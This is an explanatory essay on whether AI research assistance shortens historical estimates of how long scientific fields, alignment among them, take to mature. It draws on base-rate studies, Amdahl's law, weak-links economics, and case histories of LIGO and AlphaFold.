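# Does AI research assistance invalidate historical estimates of how long a scientific field takes to mature?

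## How long did past fields take to mature, and why might AI change that?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The two happen at the same time, often at the same companies, and many people who worry about advanced AI worry about which will succeed first. If AI systems become very powerful before anyone knows how to make them reliable, their errors may be hard to undo. How long alignment research will take to mature therefore affects how much money it should get and whether AI development should slow down.

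AI alignment is too young for its own history to show how long the field will take to mature. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, dates the field from 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem, published *Creating Friendly AI*. Forecasters in this position usually start with a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in past cases. Someone planning a metro line, for example, can ask how long other cities' lines took before looking at the local soil. For research fields, the relevant figure is maturation time, the years from a field's first deliberate work to a stated mark of maturity, such as secure funding or shared methods. The figure depends a good deal on which mark the forecaster picks.

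Past fields often took decades to mature, and some people infer that alignment will too. The objection is that human researchers did all the work in those fields. AI systems now do part of the research, and AI companies have begun to measure how much this speeds up their own projects. A field's speed-up factor is the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that it makes in one year with AI help. If that factor is large, an estimate such as "30 years" that is based on past fields may be much too long.

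### Thirty to forty years to "normal science"

In one long estimate, a field is mature when it reaches what Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, called "normal science," meaning research within a framework that a community already shares. Its members agree on which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so they can work on those problems instead of debating the foundations. Before then, rival schools tend to start again from their own first principles.

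According to this estimate, a demanding new field takes at least 30 to 40 years to reach normal science because its founders' ideas attract most of the young talent, who then spend years adding detail to the founders' models. It takes 20 or 30 years for a younger generation to produce serious criticism of those models or find common ground between rival founders. Proponents say they know of no group that has ever shortened this cycle.

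One statement of the view puts alignment's age at 10 to 15 years and the remaining wait at 25 to 35 years or more. Subtracting that age from a total maturation time of 30 to 40 years leaves 15 to 30 years, which does not quite match the stated wait. If the field instead began in 2001, it is 25 years old in 2026 and has 5 to 15 years left. The choice of starting year can therefore change the estimate by more than a decade, even before accounting for AI.

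The evidence for the figure is thin. It comes from personal acquaintance with how academic fields grow rather than from a list of cases. The claim that nobody has ever shortened the cycle is based on failing to think of an example, which is weaker evidence than searching for one and finding none. The proposed cause still deserves attention, because if the delay comes from the time researchers need to build careers on an idea and then see past it, faster laboratory work would do little to shorten it.

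### The argument from serial time

Another argument also gives an estimate of decades. Some alignment researchers think their problem needs a lot of serial time (time for steps that must follow one another, which extra workers cannot shorten). They think this because, in their experience, alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in roughly a quarter of the time. Each newcomer with the vision to lead tends to set off in a new direction. Assistants and operational support might double the speed of one such person, but a second leader hardly helps the first, and deliberate attempts to get several leaders to work in the same direction have failed.

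The proposed explanation is that there are very many possible approaches, and few people have an intuition they can follow in exploring them. Those who do rarely share the same intuition. Mathematics and physics seem to have grown in a similar way, with individuals exploring on their own and later generations following whoever had found something good.

A toy model shows why this matters. Suppose every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. If the first leader starts in year 0, the field finishes in year 30. A hundred more leaders who start in year 10 would finish in year 40, too late to help. Real paths vary in length, so extra leaders do help somewhat, because one of them may have picked a short path. Suppose path lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years and everyone starts together. One leader then needs 30 years on average. With four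 leaders, the first success comes after 24 years on average, and with nine, after 22. Adding more leaders can never bring the average below 20.

Critics of the argument point out that parallel work is especially useful when there are many directions worth trying, since somebody has to find the dead ends. They also note that alignment is no special case, because hardly any large project scales in proportion to its staff. Both points are fair, but neither removes the minimum time in the model. Maturing could take even longer, because the workable paths may be visible only to later researchers who trained knowing the first generation's failures.

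In the model, AI could help by adding researchers or by making each step faster. Adding a million AI researchers who each need 30 years would not bring the finishing date forward, but an AI system that let one researcher cover the same path in three years would bring it forward a lot. The argument from serial time is therefore a strong reason to doubt that more researchers would shorten the timeline, but it applies to faster steps only if some steps cannot be sped up.

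*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives some idea of how loosely effort and calendar time have gone together. The essay compares problems by person-years, one person-year being a year of full-time work by one person, with rough estimates that its author got from chatbots:

| Problem | Person-years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of steam engines | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 200 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo Moon programme | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 |
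| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far | 55 so far |
| Alignment | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | 25 so far |

Nearly all the rocketry effort fell between 1958 and 1972, after the United States had decided to spend heavily. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It has received little work over five decades, and the essay suggests this is because so few people are able or willing to work on it. Money sped up Apollo but could not easily have sped up progress on P versus NP. Nobody knows whether alignment is more like Apollo or P versus NP. The numbers are too uncertain to support strong conclusions, but they do show that alignment has already received about as much work as steam safety did in nearly two centuries.

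The same essay raises the objection that a data centre full of AI systems with near-genius ability, if people could trust them, might add millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years. Humans would still do the planning, supervision, checking and replication. The essay adds an important qualification, that safety work of this kind consists very largely of those four tasks.

### Ten technology fields

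The most systematic figures come from Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who studied how academic fields that aim to build a technology become self-sustaining. Snodin did the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford. *Self-sustaining fields literature review* (Kinniment, 2021) reviews existing research on how fields emerge. The two found that most of this research used publication data, such as citation networks, to spot topics likely to grow over the next five years or so. None of it answered their question, so they collected the histories of fields themselves.

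They chose ten fields: artificial intelligence, atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom), clean meat (meat grown from cells), DNA nanotechnology, fusion power, genetic circuits, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid state batteries, and "strategies for engineered negligible senescence", a programme for repairing the damage of ageing. They wanted fields with a clear technological goal in which academic research played a large part. They favoured recent fields, and also large ones, partly because large fields leave better records. For each field they identified an origin year, when someone first explored the technology on purpose, and an establishment year, when the field became self-sustaining. They also recorded, year by year, which of 29 conditions held, such as whether an early prototype existed.

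A field counts as self-sustaining when it can attract money and skilled people for future work without depending on a small group of backers. Snodin and Kinniment looked for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups seeking it, and a shared identity that includes agreement on the main problems. Quantum computing did not qualify in 1993, when a few theorists worked on it with money meant for basic physics. It qualified in 1996. By then Peter Shor had published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes, and the US government was calling for research proposals.

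Eight of the ten fields reached this mark, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The median is 18. Genetic circuits took the shortest time, and clean meat took the longest, from around 1950, when Willem van Eelen began working on the idea, to 2013, when the scientist Mark Post presented a cultured hamburger at a televised tasting. Atomically precise manufacturing and the ageing programme had not become self-sustaining when the study ended, 31 years after origin in one case and 40 in the other.

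Leaving out the unfinished fields makes the average time to maturity look too short. Snodin therefore also used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for data in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. It counts each unfinished field for as long as the record runs, and it gives a mean of 31 years for all ten fields, against 23.5 for the eight successes alone. The higher figure is fragile because about 11 of its 31 years come from the stretch between year 26 and year 63, when only three fields were still unestablished: clean meat and the two unfinished ones. Six of the eight successes took between 16 and 26 years.

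Snodin cautions that these numbers are not a forecast for a typical field. The pair usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and could often have justified several establishment years. The same person judged both the conditions and the establishment year, and may have favoured years in which several conditions changed at once. Selection is a larger worry, and could bias the times in either direction. A preference for big, ambitious technologies may have made the times too long, but fields that made some progress and then faded are hard to find, so the sample probably includes too few failures, which makes the times look too short. The researchers learned of the two unestablished fields through communities interested in futurism, and these fields may be unusual in other ways.

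The 18-year and 30-to-40-year figures measure different things, so the first doesn't refute the second and averaging them would be a mistake. Snodin and Kinniment's criterion is largely that funding continues and groups keep applying for it. Kuhn's is agreement on the field's foundations, which members can dispute long after funding is secure. The two criteria overlap only in that Snodin and Kinniment also require agreement on the main problems. Neither has much to do with whether a field has achieved its goals. In 1996, quantum computing had only just seen its first experimental logic gate, and nobody had a useful quantum computer. In alignment, people mostly care about whether the methods work, so both figures measure an earlier stage than the one that matters.

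### What the waiting was for

A base rate gives the number of years fields took to mature but not the reason, and the objection from AI depends on the reason. Histories of past fields suggest four bottlenecks, or steps that limit the pace of research as a whole: instruments, experiments, new concepts and agreement among researchers. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* shows all four in its short histories of ten fields, though it describes those histories as speculative attempts by non-experts.

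Ned Seeman worked on DNA nanotechnology largely alone for some 20 years, until the tools for making and analysing DNA structures were good enough to produce results that drew in other groups. The five-year figure for genetic circuits looks short partly because it is counted from a late start, after two decades of improvement in sequencing and in techniques for handling DNA. In five of the eight established fields, advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field was established. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* argues more generally that how fast new fields open depends mainly on how fast scientists create new tools. Its examples include particle detectors, which launched high-energy physics, and randomised controlled trials, which launched experimental economics. This argument explains how fields begin better than it explains how long they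 then take to mature.

Researchers working on RNA vaccines had their main tool, a cheap method for copying genetic material, early on, and they got a strong first result in the early 1990s. Then animals died from the side effects and funders lost interest. Two scientists spent about a decade finding a way around the problem. Much of that time went on experiments, whose pace was limited by how fast living tissue responds. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes a related argument in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* (March 2026). Companies could train AI on language, art and music because billions of examples already existed online. He thinks medicine has no comparable store of data, so even an AI far more able than any human could not cure everything in a few years. His argument applies to alignment only to the extent that alignment research also depends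 on data nobody has yet collected.

The arrival of new concepts is harder to predict. Shor's algorithm turned quantum computing from a curiosity into a strategic concern within two years, the only one of the ten cases in which a theoretical result changed a field's prospects so sharply. Safe steam engines depended partly on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, which took most of the nineteenth century to develop. The argument from serial time is essentially that progress in alignment depends on a similar new concept.

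The historical evidence of how far researchers agreed comes from their meetings and networks, and sometimes from their hostility. The Dartmouth workshop brought many of the first AI researchers into one room for the first time and gave the field an identity. Fusion researchers worked in secret national programmes until governments declassified the subject, and the field then came together at once. Mainstream scientists opposed both of the unestablished fields, but did not oppose any of the eight others when they became established. The two unestablished fields also lacked early prototypes, which all eight others had, so the data cannot separate the effect of opposition from the effect of lacking a prototype.

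Funding alone was not enough to establish a field. All eight successful fields had funders willing to accept failure before becoming established, but some took more than ten years to become established after first receiving this funding, and the two unestablished fields had received it for at least a decade. Snodin found that the number of favourable conditions tracked establishment closely, and took this as mild evidence against one decisive intervention. If that is right, and AI helps with only one bottleneck, the others would still limit how quickly a field matures.

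### What "invalidates" could mean

People who say that AI invalidates the historical estimates may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most sweeping claim is that past fields no longer resemble the new one, so their timings tell us nothing about it. A forecaster who believed this would discard both the 18-year and the 30-to-40-year figures and start from the details of alignment research itself. Supporting the claim would require showing that whatever slowed the old fields does not slow this one, and the speed and number of AI systems are not enough to show that. It helps the case that alignment experiments run on computers and need no animals. But the generational explanation, if true, concerns the habits of research communities, which would still resemble those of earlier fields for as long as humans have to be convinced.

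A more modest claim is that the old figures are still a starting point but should be shortened. If AI made every step of research three times as fast, a field that would have needed 18 years to mature would need six. If it sped up only some steps, the reduction would be smaller and would depend on which steps they were. On this view, the historical record is still useful because it shows which steps took the most time.

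AI could also shorten the time alignment research takes without improving its chances of being finished in time. Safety depends on how far alignment research has come relative to capabilities. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment needs 20 more years and AI systems dangerous enough to require it are 10 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the dangerous systems arrive after two years and the solution after four. Alignment would still come too late, as people had concluded from the 20-year forecast, even though the forecast itself was badly wrong.

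Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. On this view, a real science of how artificial minds work would make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. Capabilities researchers also need not wait for that science, because the quickest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to shed little light on how they work. Soares offers this as a judgement about how research tends to go, not a measurement. If he is right, AI assistance could make every historical estimate too long and still leave alignment further behind capabilities.

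## How much faster does a field move when AI speeds up only part of the work?

AI speeds up some steps of research more than others, and the steps it speeds up least soon take up most of the remaining time. Computer designers met the same problem when they tried to run programs faster by splitting them among many processors. Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl, describes this limit and applies to research almost unchanged.

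### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project used to take T years, and a share f of that time went on work that AI can do s times as fast. That work now takes fT/s years instead of fT. The rest still takes (1 − f)T years. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up factor for the whole project:

speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks toward zero, so the speed-up factor can never exceed 1/(1 − f). If AI helps with half the work, the project can go at most twice as fast, even if that half takes no time. When AI speeds up different steps by different amounts, the project's new total time is the sum of each step's original time divided by that step's speed-up factor.

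Take a field that needs 30 years to mature. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Step | Years without AI | Times faster with AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Experiments | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Finding concepts | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Reaching agreement | 6 | 1 (no change) | 6 |
| Whole field | 30 | about 2.5 | 12.2 |

AI makes the longest step ten times as fast, but the field matures only about 2.5 times as fast. Reaching agreement still takes six years, which used to be a fifth of the total time and is now almost half. The field would need those six years even if AI did everything else instantly.

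Speeding up routine analysis further would achieve little. Eliminating the 1.2 years it still takes would reduce the total to 11 years, while halving the time that agreement takes would reduce it to 9.2.

The result also depends heavily on how the original 30 years are divided among the steps. The next table uses the same four speed-ups and changes only each step's share of the time.

| Years on analysis, experiments, concepts, agreement | Years with AI | Speed-up factor | Shortest possible time |
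|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 6, 6 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 6 years |
| 21, 3, 3, 3 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 3 years |
| 3, 3, 18, 6 | 16.3 | 1.8 | 6 years |
| 3, 3, 6, 18 | 22.3 | 1.3 | 18 years |

Real fields probably differ at least this much. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy guesses that AI can address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, where experiments need few resources and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. Duraisamy's guess for commercial aviation is 30%, because companies still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. If these guesses are right, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 10 times in pure mathematics and 1.4 times in commercial aviation. Nobody has measured either percentage, but they differ so much that a single speed-up factor for "science" would mislead.

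### Weak links

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of steps. Economists' "weak links" models describe the same kind of limit more generally, allowing people to move money and effort between tasks. In these models, output depends on many tasks, and the least improved task holds back the whole. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

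The elasticity of substitution determines how much the weak links matter. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. At zero, output depends only on the scarcest task. At one or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Between zero and one, extra work on a plentiful task helps less and less, and output has a ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that ceiling for the case where machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy. With an elasticity σ below one, output rises by a factor of

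(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula gives Amdahl's limit. The main example is cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by only 18% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. It would more than triple output if σ is 0.75, and the gain would have no limit if σ is 1. The gain therefore depends far more on the elasticity than on how good the machines become.

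Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy as a whole. Part of their evidence is that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

Research may behave differently from the wider economy. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They imply an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field, the value at which the weak-links formula matches Amdahl's law. The estimates compare teams that differ in their people, not in the machines they use, so they are indirect evidence about AI.

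About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on people. Benjamin Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at everything the other third pays for, progress per dollar would rise to 2.25 times its current level, whereas Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 times. His figure is higher because a laboratory whose machine tasks cost nothing could spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks. That is 1.5 times as much as it spent on them before, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25.

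This extra gain disappears if the remaining steps need serial time, because more money cannot shorten them. Suppose infinitely capable AI also took over 90% of the research tasks that people now do, leaving people with tasks that used to take a fifteenth of the budget. Benjamin Jones's formula then gives a speed-up of 15 times 15, or 225-fold. If extra money could not speed up those last tasks, the limit would be 15-fold.

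The formula also shows that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. However good the AI is, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until it takes over about half of the research tasks people now do. If it takes over 60% of them, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80% they need to become only ten times as productive.

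For the same reason, progress may stay modest for years and then jump. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup doubles each time the share of work that AI cannot speed up halves, so most of the gain comes with the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in simulations of the economy. If machines keep improving at their past rate, automation leaves incomes in 2060 only 13% above their earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

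In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects to how seriously each side takes weak links. Some critics accept that weak links exist but expect them to disappear sooner. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

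### Is there a tenfold limit?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a task made up of many small decisions. An AI agent can make the routine ones by itself. The rest are novel, meaning the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to spell it out. People also have to check the output and correct mistakes. A better agent lowers the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In one of Liang's simulations, an agent that can infer 99% of what the person wants cuts human effort per decision from 1.05 units to 0.06, and most of what remains is checking.

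Liang supposes that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the one before. With f = 0.9, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold. Adding more agents cannot raise that limit, because the insights have to be worked out in order.

The paper uses this limit to explain a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. The forecast fits the limit less well than Liang suggests. At the limit of ten times the old pace, a century of progress takes ten years, so doing it in five would exceed the limit. Even ten years would require routine work to take no time at all. Liang considers a tenfold speed-up of routine work (s = 10) plausible. Under the law, that would speed up the field 5.3 times overall,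 and a century of progress would take 19 years.

The 10% is also an assumption. The limit would be twentyfold if insight made up 5% of the work, and fivefold if it made up 20%. The tenfold limit also holds only while insight comes at human speed. Liang accepts that an AI system that could do the insight steps itself, and think 100 times as fast as a person, could get through a year's worth of them in a few days.

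Liang describes other conditions under which the model would fail. Automatic tests or formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, could remove most of the checking work. An agent that kept learning during a task would need less and less instruction, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to fail.

### Harder ideas and more effort

Amdahl's law also assumes that each step involves a fixed amount of work, but in many industries the work needed for each advance has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the rate of progress across industries, products and firms, and found that effort had risen substantially while progress per unit of effort had fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining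 that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Research productivity in the United States as a whole halves about every 13 years, according to Bloom and colleagues, quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Progress need not stop, as *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out, and so far growing effort has largely made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

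Ideas become harder to find because of progress rather than the passing of time. A field moving at ten times its old pace would use up its easier ideas ten times as fast, and research effort would have to double about every 1.3 years to maintain that pace. A single large improvement in AI would therefore speed a field up at first and then have less effect, unless AI kept improving. Benjamin Jones expects this pattern wherever progress makes further progress harder.

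Harder ideas also complicate the historical figures, because a field that took 30 years to mature usually had far more researchers at the end than at the beginning. If AI compressed those years into 12, the field would have less time to add researchers, and AI would have to make up for the missing researchers as well as speed up each step. However, Bloom and colleagues' best-known case comes from a mature industry. A young field may still have plenty of easy ideas, or its early discoveries may make later ones easier, which Benjamin Jones's model also allows.

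AI might supply enough extra research effort to overcome these obstacles. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how much effort would have to rise to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They assume that researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate one another's work, so the pace of progress is proportional to effort to the power of 0.75. Going ten times as fast then takes about 21.5 times the effort. Because ideas also get harder to find, effort must keep growing by 40% a year for the decade, instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by another 29. In total, effort would have to rise about 600-fold.

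MacAskill and Moorhouse then account for research's need for experiments and equipment, and raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They still expect AI to exceed it easily. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, a ten-million-fold rise. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If research effort grew at the same rate, it would rise 600-fold in under three years and 10,000-fold in four.

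The weaker part of the argument is how it combines thinking with the other inputs to research. The formula behind the 10,000-fold figure has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In weak-links models, a shortage of experiments limits progress however much thinking is added. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking accounts for 70% of research effort. If that is right but the elasticity is 0.5, the estimate for the median research field, unlimited thinking would raise total effort by at most 3.3 times and the pace of progress by about 2.5 times. No amount of AI research effort would then produce a century of progress in a decade unless experiments and equipment grew too.

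MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a similar worry in a footnote, using a model in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and must wait for experiments. In this model, a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under that model.

They have several replies to the objection that experiments would hold research back. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and other areas that need few physical experiments, even if particle physics made no progress. That may be true of technology as a whole, but it helps little in forecasting a single field, which has to get past its own slow steps. Their other replies apply more directly to a single field. AI researchers could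 reuse old data, replace some physical experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments. Investment in equipment would rise, and robots might later run the laboratories. These other replies all imply that AI would change how researchers do the slow steps, which Amdahl's law does not account for.

### When the law's assumptions fail

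Amdahl's law assumes that the shares of work stay fixed, that one step finishes before the next begins, and that researchers find no new way around a slow step. All these assumptions can fail, so the actual speedup can be larger or smaller than the law predicts.

New tools change the shares because they often create new work for people. Computers transformed data analysis in particle physics, but Benjamin Jones notes that people still do a large share of the important tasks. If AI-generated results in the 30-year example needed two extra years of human checking, the total would rise from 12.2 to 14.2 years and the speed-up factor would fall to 2.1.

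AI's share of the work can also grow as machines take over tasks from people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in US business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks they did in 1950 but had taken on no new ones. A speed-up factor that a laboratory measures this year depends on how people and AI currently divide the work, so it may soon be out of date.

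When steps overlap, the total time is less than their sum. Suppose the six years of reaching agreement in the example ran alongside the other 24 years of work. The field would take 24 years to mature without AI. With AI, the other steps take 6.2 years, so the field matures 3.9 times faster. Speeding up those steps further could raise this only to 4 times, because agreement still takes six years.

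If reaching agreement took the full 30 years, in parallel with the other steps, speeding up those steps would save no time. This is roughly what follows if fields mature only when a younger generation replaces their founders. Agreement would then continue throughout the field's history and take much longer than the six years in the example.

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a test and running it, but they note that a scientist designing a test may realise the question was wrong and start again. Their model multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles overall productivity, without the ceiling that Amdahl's law imposes.

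That is too generous as a general rule, but better work early on can reduce how often slow work has to be repeated later. If AI helped researchers choose their ideas so well that they needed only half as many experiments, the six years of experiments in the example would fall to three, even if each experiment took as long as before.

The most hopeful possibility is that researchers find a new way to do a slow step. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in the economy by assuming that tasks stay the same while the procedures for doing them can change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, the six-year minimum in the example holds only if researchers have to reach agreement the way they did in the past.

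AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that AI can greatly speed up one part of the work without making the whole much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed about 80 years, at the current rate, to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold depended on training data that, by Duraisamy's estimate, took something like 100,000 years of work by doctoral students to produce. And the shape of a protein is only one of the things drug developers need to know. Benjamin Jones observes that AlphaFold has not, by itself, made drug design as a whole much faster, because candidate drugs must still go through tests in cells, animals and people.

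## Can AI speed up the building of instruments and the running of experiments?

Experiments hold up a field in two ways. Sometimes researchers know what they want to measure but have to wait for an instrument that can measure it, as with gravitational waves. At other times they have the instrument, but each measurement is slow, as with protein structures.

### Forty-three years from design to signal

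Albert Einstein predicted in 1916 that moving masses send out gravitational waves, faint ripples that stretch and squeeze space as they pass. Nobody had a way to look for them until the 1960s, when Joseph Weber hung up large aluminium cylinders that were supposed to ring as a wave went through. Weber announced detections in 1969, but other groups built similar cylinders and found nothing. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out a different design, which splits a laser beam between two long arms at right angles and compares the returning light to detect slight differences in the arms' lengths. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which uses this design, recorded its first signal in September 2015.

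| Period | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1990 | Prototypes, studies of noise and the search for money, until a US science board approved construction | 18 |
| 1990 to 2002 | Winning funds from Congress, building two sites and tuning the detectors | 12 |
| 2002 to 2010 | Observing without finding a signal | 8 |
| 2010 to 2015 | Installing and tuning more sensitive detectors | 5 |

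Much of the work on LIGO went into keeping out other disturbances, because a strong gravitational wave changes the length of a four-kilometre arm by roughly a thousandth of the width of a proton. Physicists had to calculate which sources of noise mattered. They also had to compute the wave shapes that colliding black holes should produce, so that analysts could search the data for matches. AI could have helped with both calculations.

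If AI had cut the first 18 years to two and changed nothing else, the first signal would have come in 1999, after 27 years instead of 43, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Even that overstates the gain, because good enough lasers and mirrors did not exist in the 1970s.

Better analysis could not have found a signal in the eight years of data without one either. The first detectors worked as planned but were not sensitive enough. Their replacements could detect collisions about three times as far away, and so covered nearly 30 times the volume of space. They detected a wave almost as soon as they were running. The team could hardly have skipped the first detectors, because it used them to learn how to run a machine of that size.

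Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect physical testing to matter more as AI improves. When AI can produce hypotheses for almost nothing, the money and equipment to test them run short. In particle physics and astronomy, a test may need a facility that takes years to build and that many other teams also want to use.

Fusion researchers are still waiting for the reactor of ITER, an international fusion project. Construction began in 2013, and the first experiments with plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, will not start before the mid-2030s, according to *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay by Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024). Between 2019 and 2021, Google DeepMind worked with a Swiss university to train an AI system that controls the shape of plasma in a simulated reactor. Such work could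 help researchers make much better use of ITER's time once the reactor runs, but it does not get the reactor built sooner. Griffin and colleagues expect simulations to guide physical experiments more often than replace them.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. John Kendrew and colleagues published the first rough structure of a protein, myoglobin, in 1958. Biologists have found most structures since then by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal from copies of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. A single structure can take years and cost about $100,000, according to Griffin and colleagues.

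In 1971 crystallographers opened the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of protein structures, with seven entries. It held fewer than a thousand in 1990 and about 170,000 in 2020. Late that year AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind had trained on the archive, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could. Biologists could trust the result because it came from a competition, held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet released. A free database now offers AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins.

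Whether AI sped up the field depends on the starting date. Measured from 1971, the field took 49 years to reach AlphaFold 2, and AI contributed little during most of them. By this measure, AI drew on slow laboratory work that people had already done. At $100,000 each, the structures in the archive represent something like $17 billion of that work. A similar system would probably have failed in 1990, even on today's computers, because it would have had too few structures to learn from.

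Many biologists who started a project after 2020 can look up in minutes a protein's shape that might once have taken years to find. Other AI systems also use the predictions. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins, on more than 100 million of AlphaFold's predicted structures as well as on the archive. Another of its systems, AlphaMissense, classified 89% of the 71 million possible single-letter changes to human proteins as either likely harmful or likely harmless. Laboratory tests of such changes often cover only one protein at a time.

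Both counts are right, which suggests adjusting a historical estimate in two parts. A field's waiting time includes the years spent gathering measurements and the years spent working out what they mean. AI can greatly shorten the interpretation and make further measurements of the same kind unnecessary, but somebody has to gather the first large collection. Other fields may already hold unused collections, such as the decades of unreleased data from publicly funded fusion experiments that Griffin and colleagues mention.

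A large collection also needs to be consistent. The Protein Data Bank was unusually good because journals would only publish structures that researchers had deposited, and because professional curators kept the entries to a common standard. Geneticists deposit a great deal of data too, but their standards vary, and users often have to reprocess the data before combining it. A young field that wants a tool like AlphaFold therefore has to decide what to record, and in what form, before anyone knows which records will matter.

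### How far could biomedical research speed up?

AlphaFold replaced one kind of measurement, but most laboratory work has no such replacement yet, so it matters how much faster AI could make the existing steps. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. It divides them into physical tasks (running experiments) and cognitive tasks (everything else, from reading the literature to publishing).

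The reported speed-ups fell into two groups. One was below 3 times, and the other was above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones. From the lower group, the researchers took a factor of 2 for what current AI could achieve across a whole project. From the upper group, they took 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive tasks, as a scenario for much more capable AI that works with little supervision. They call these upper values conservative because some reported figures are higher.

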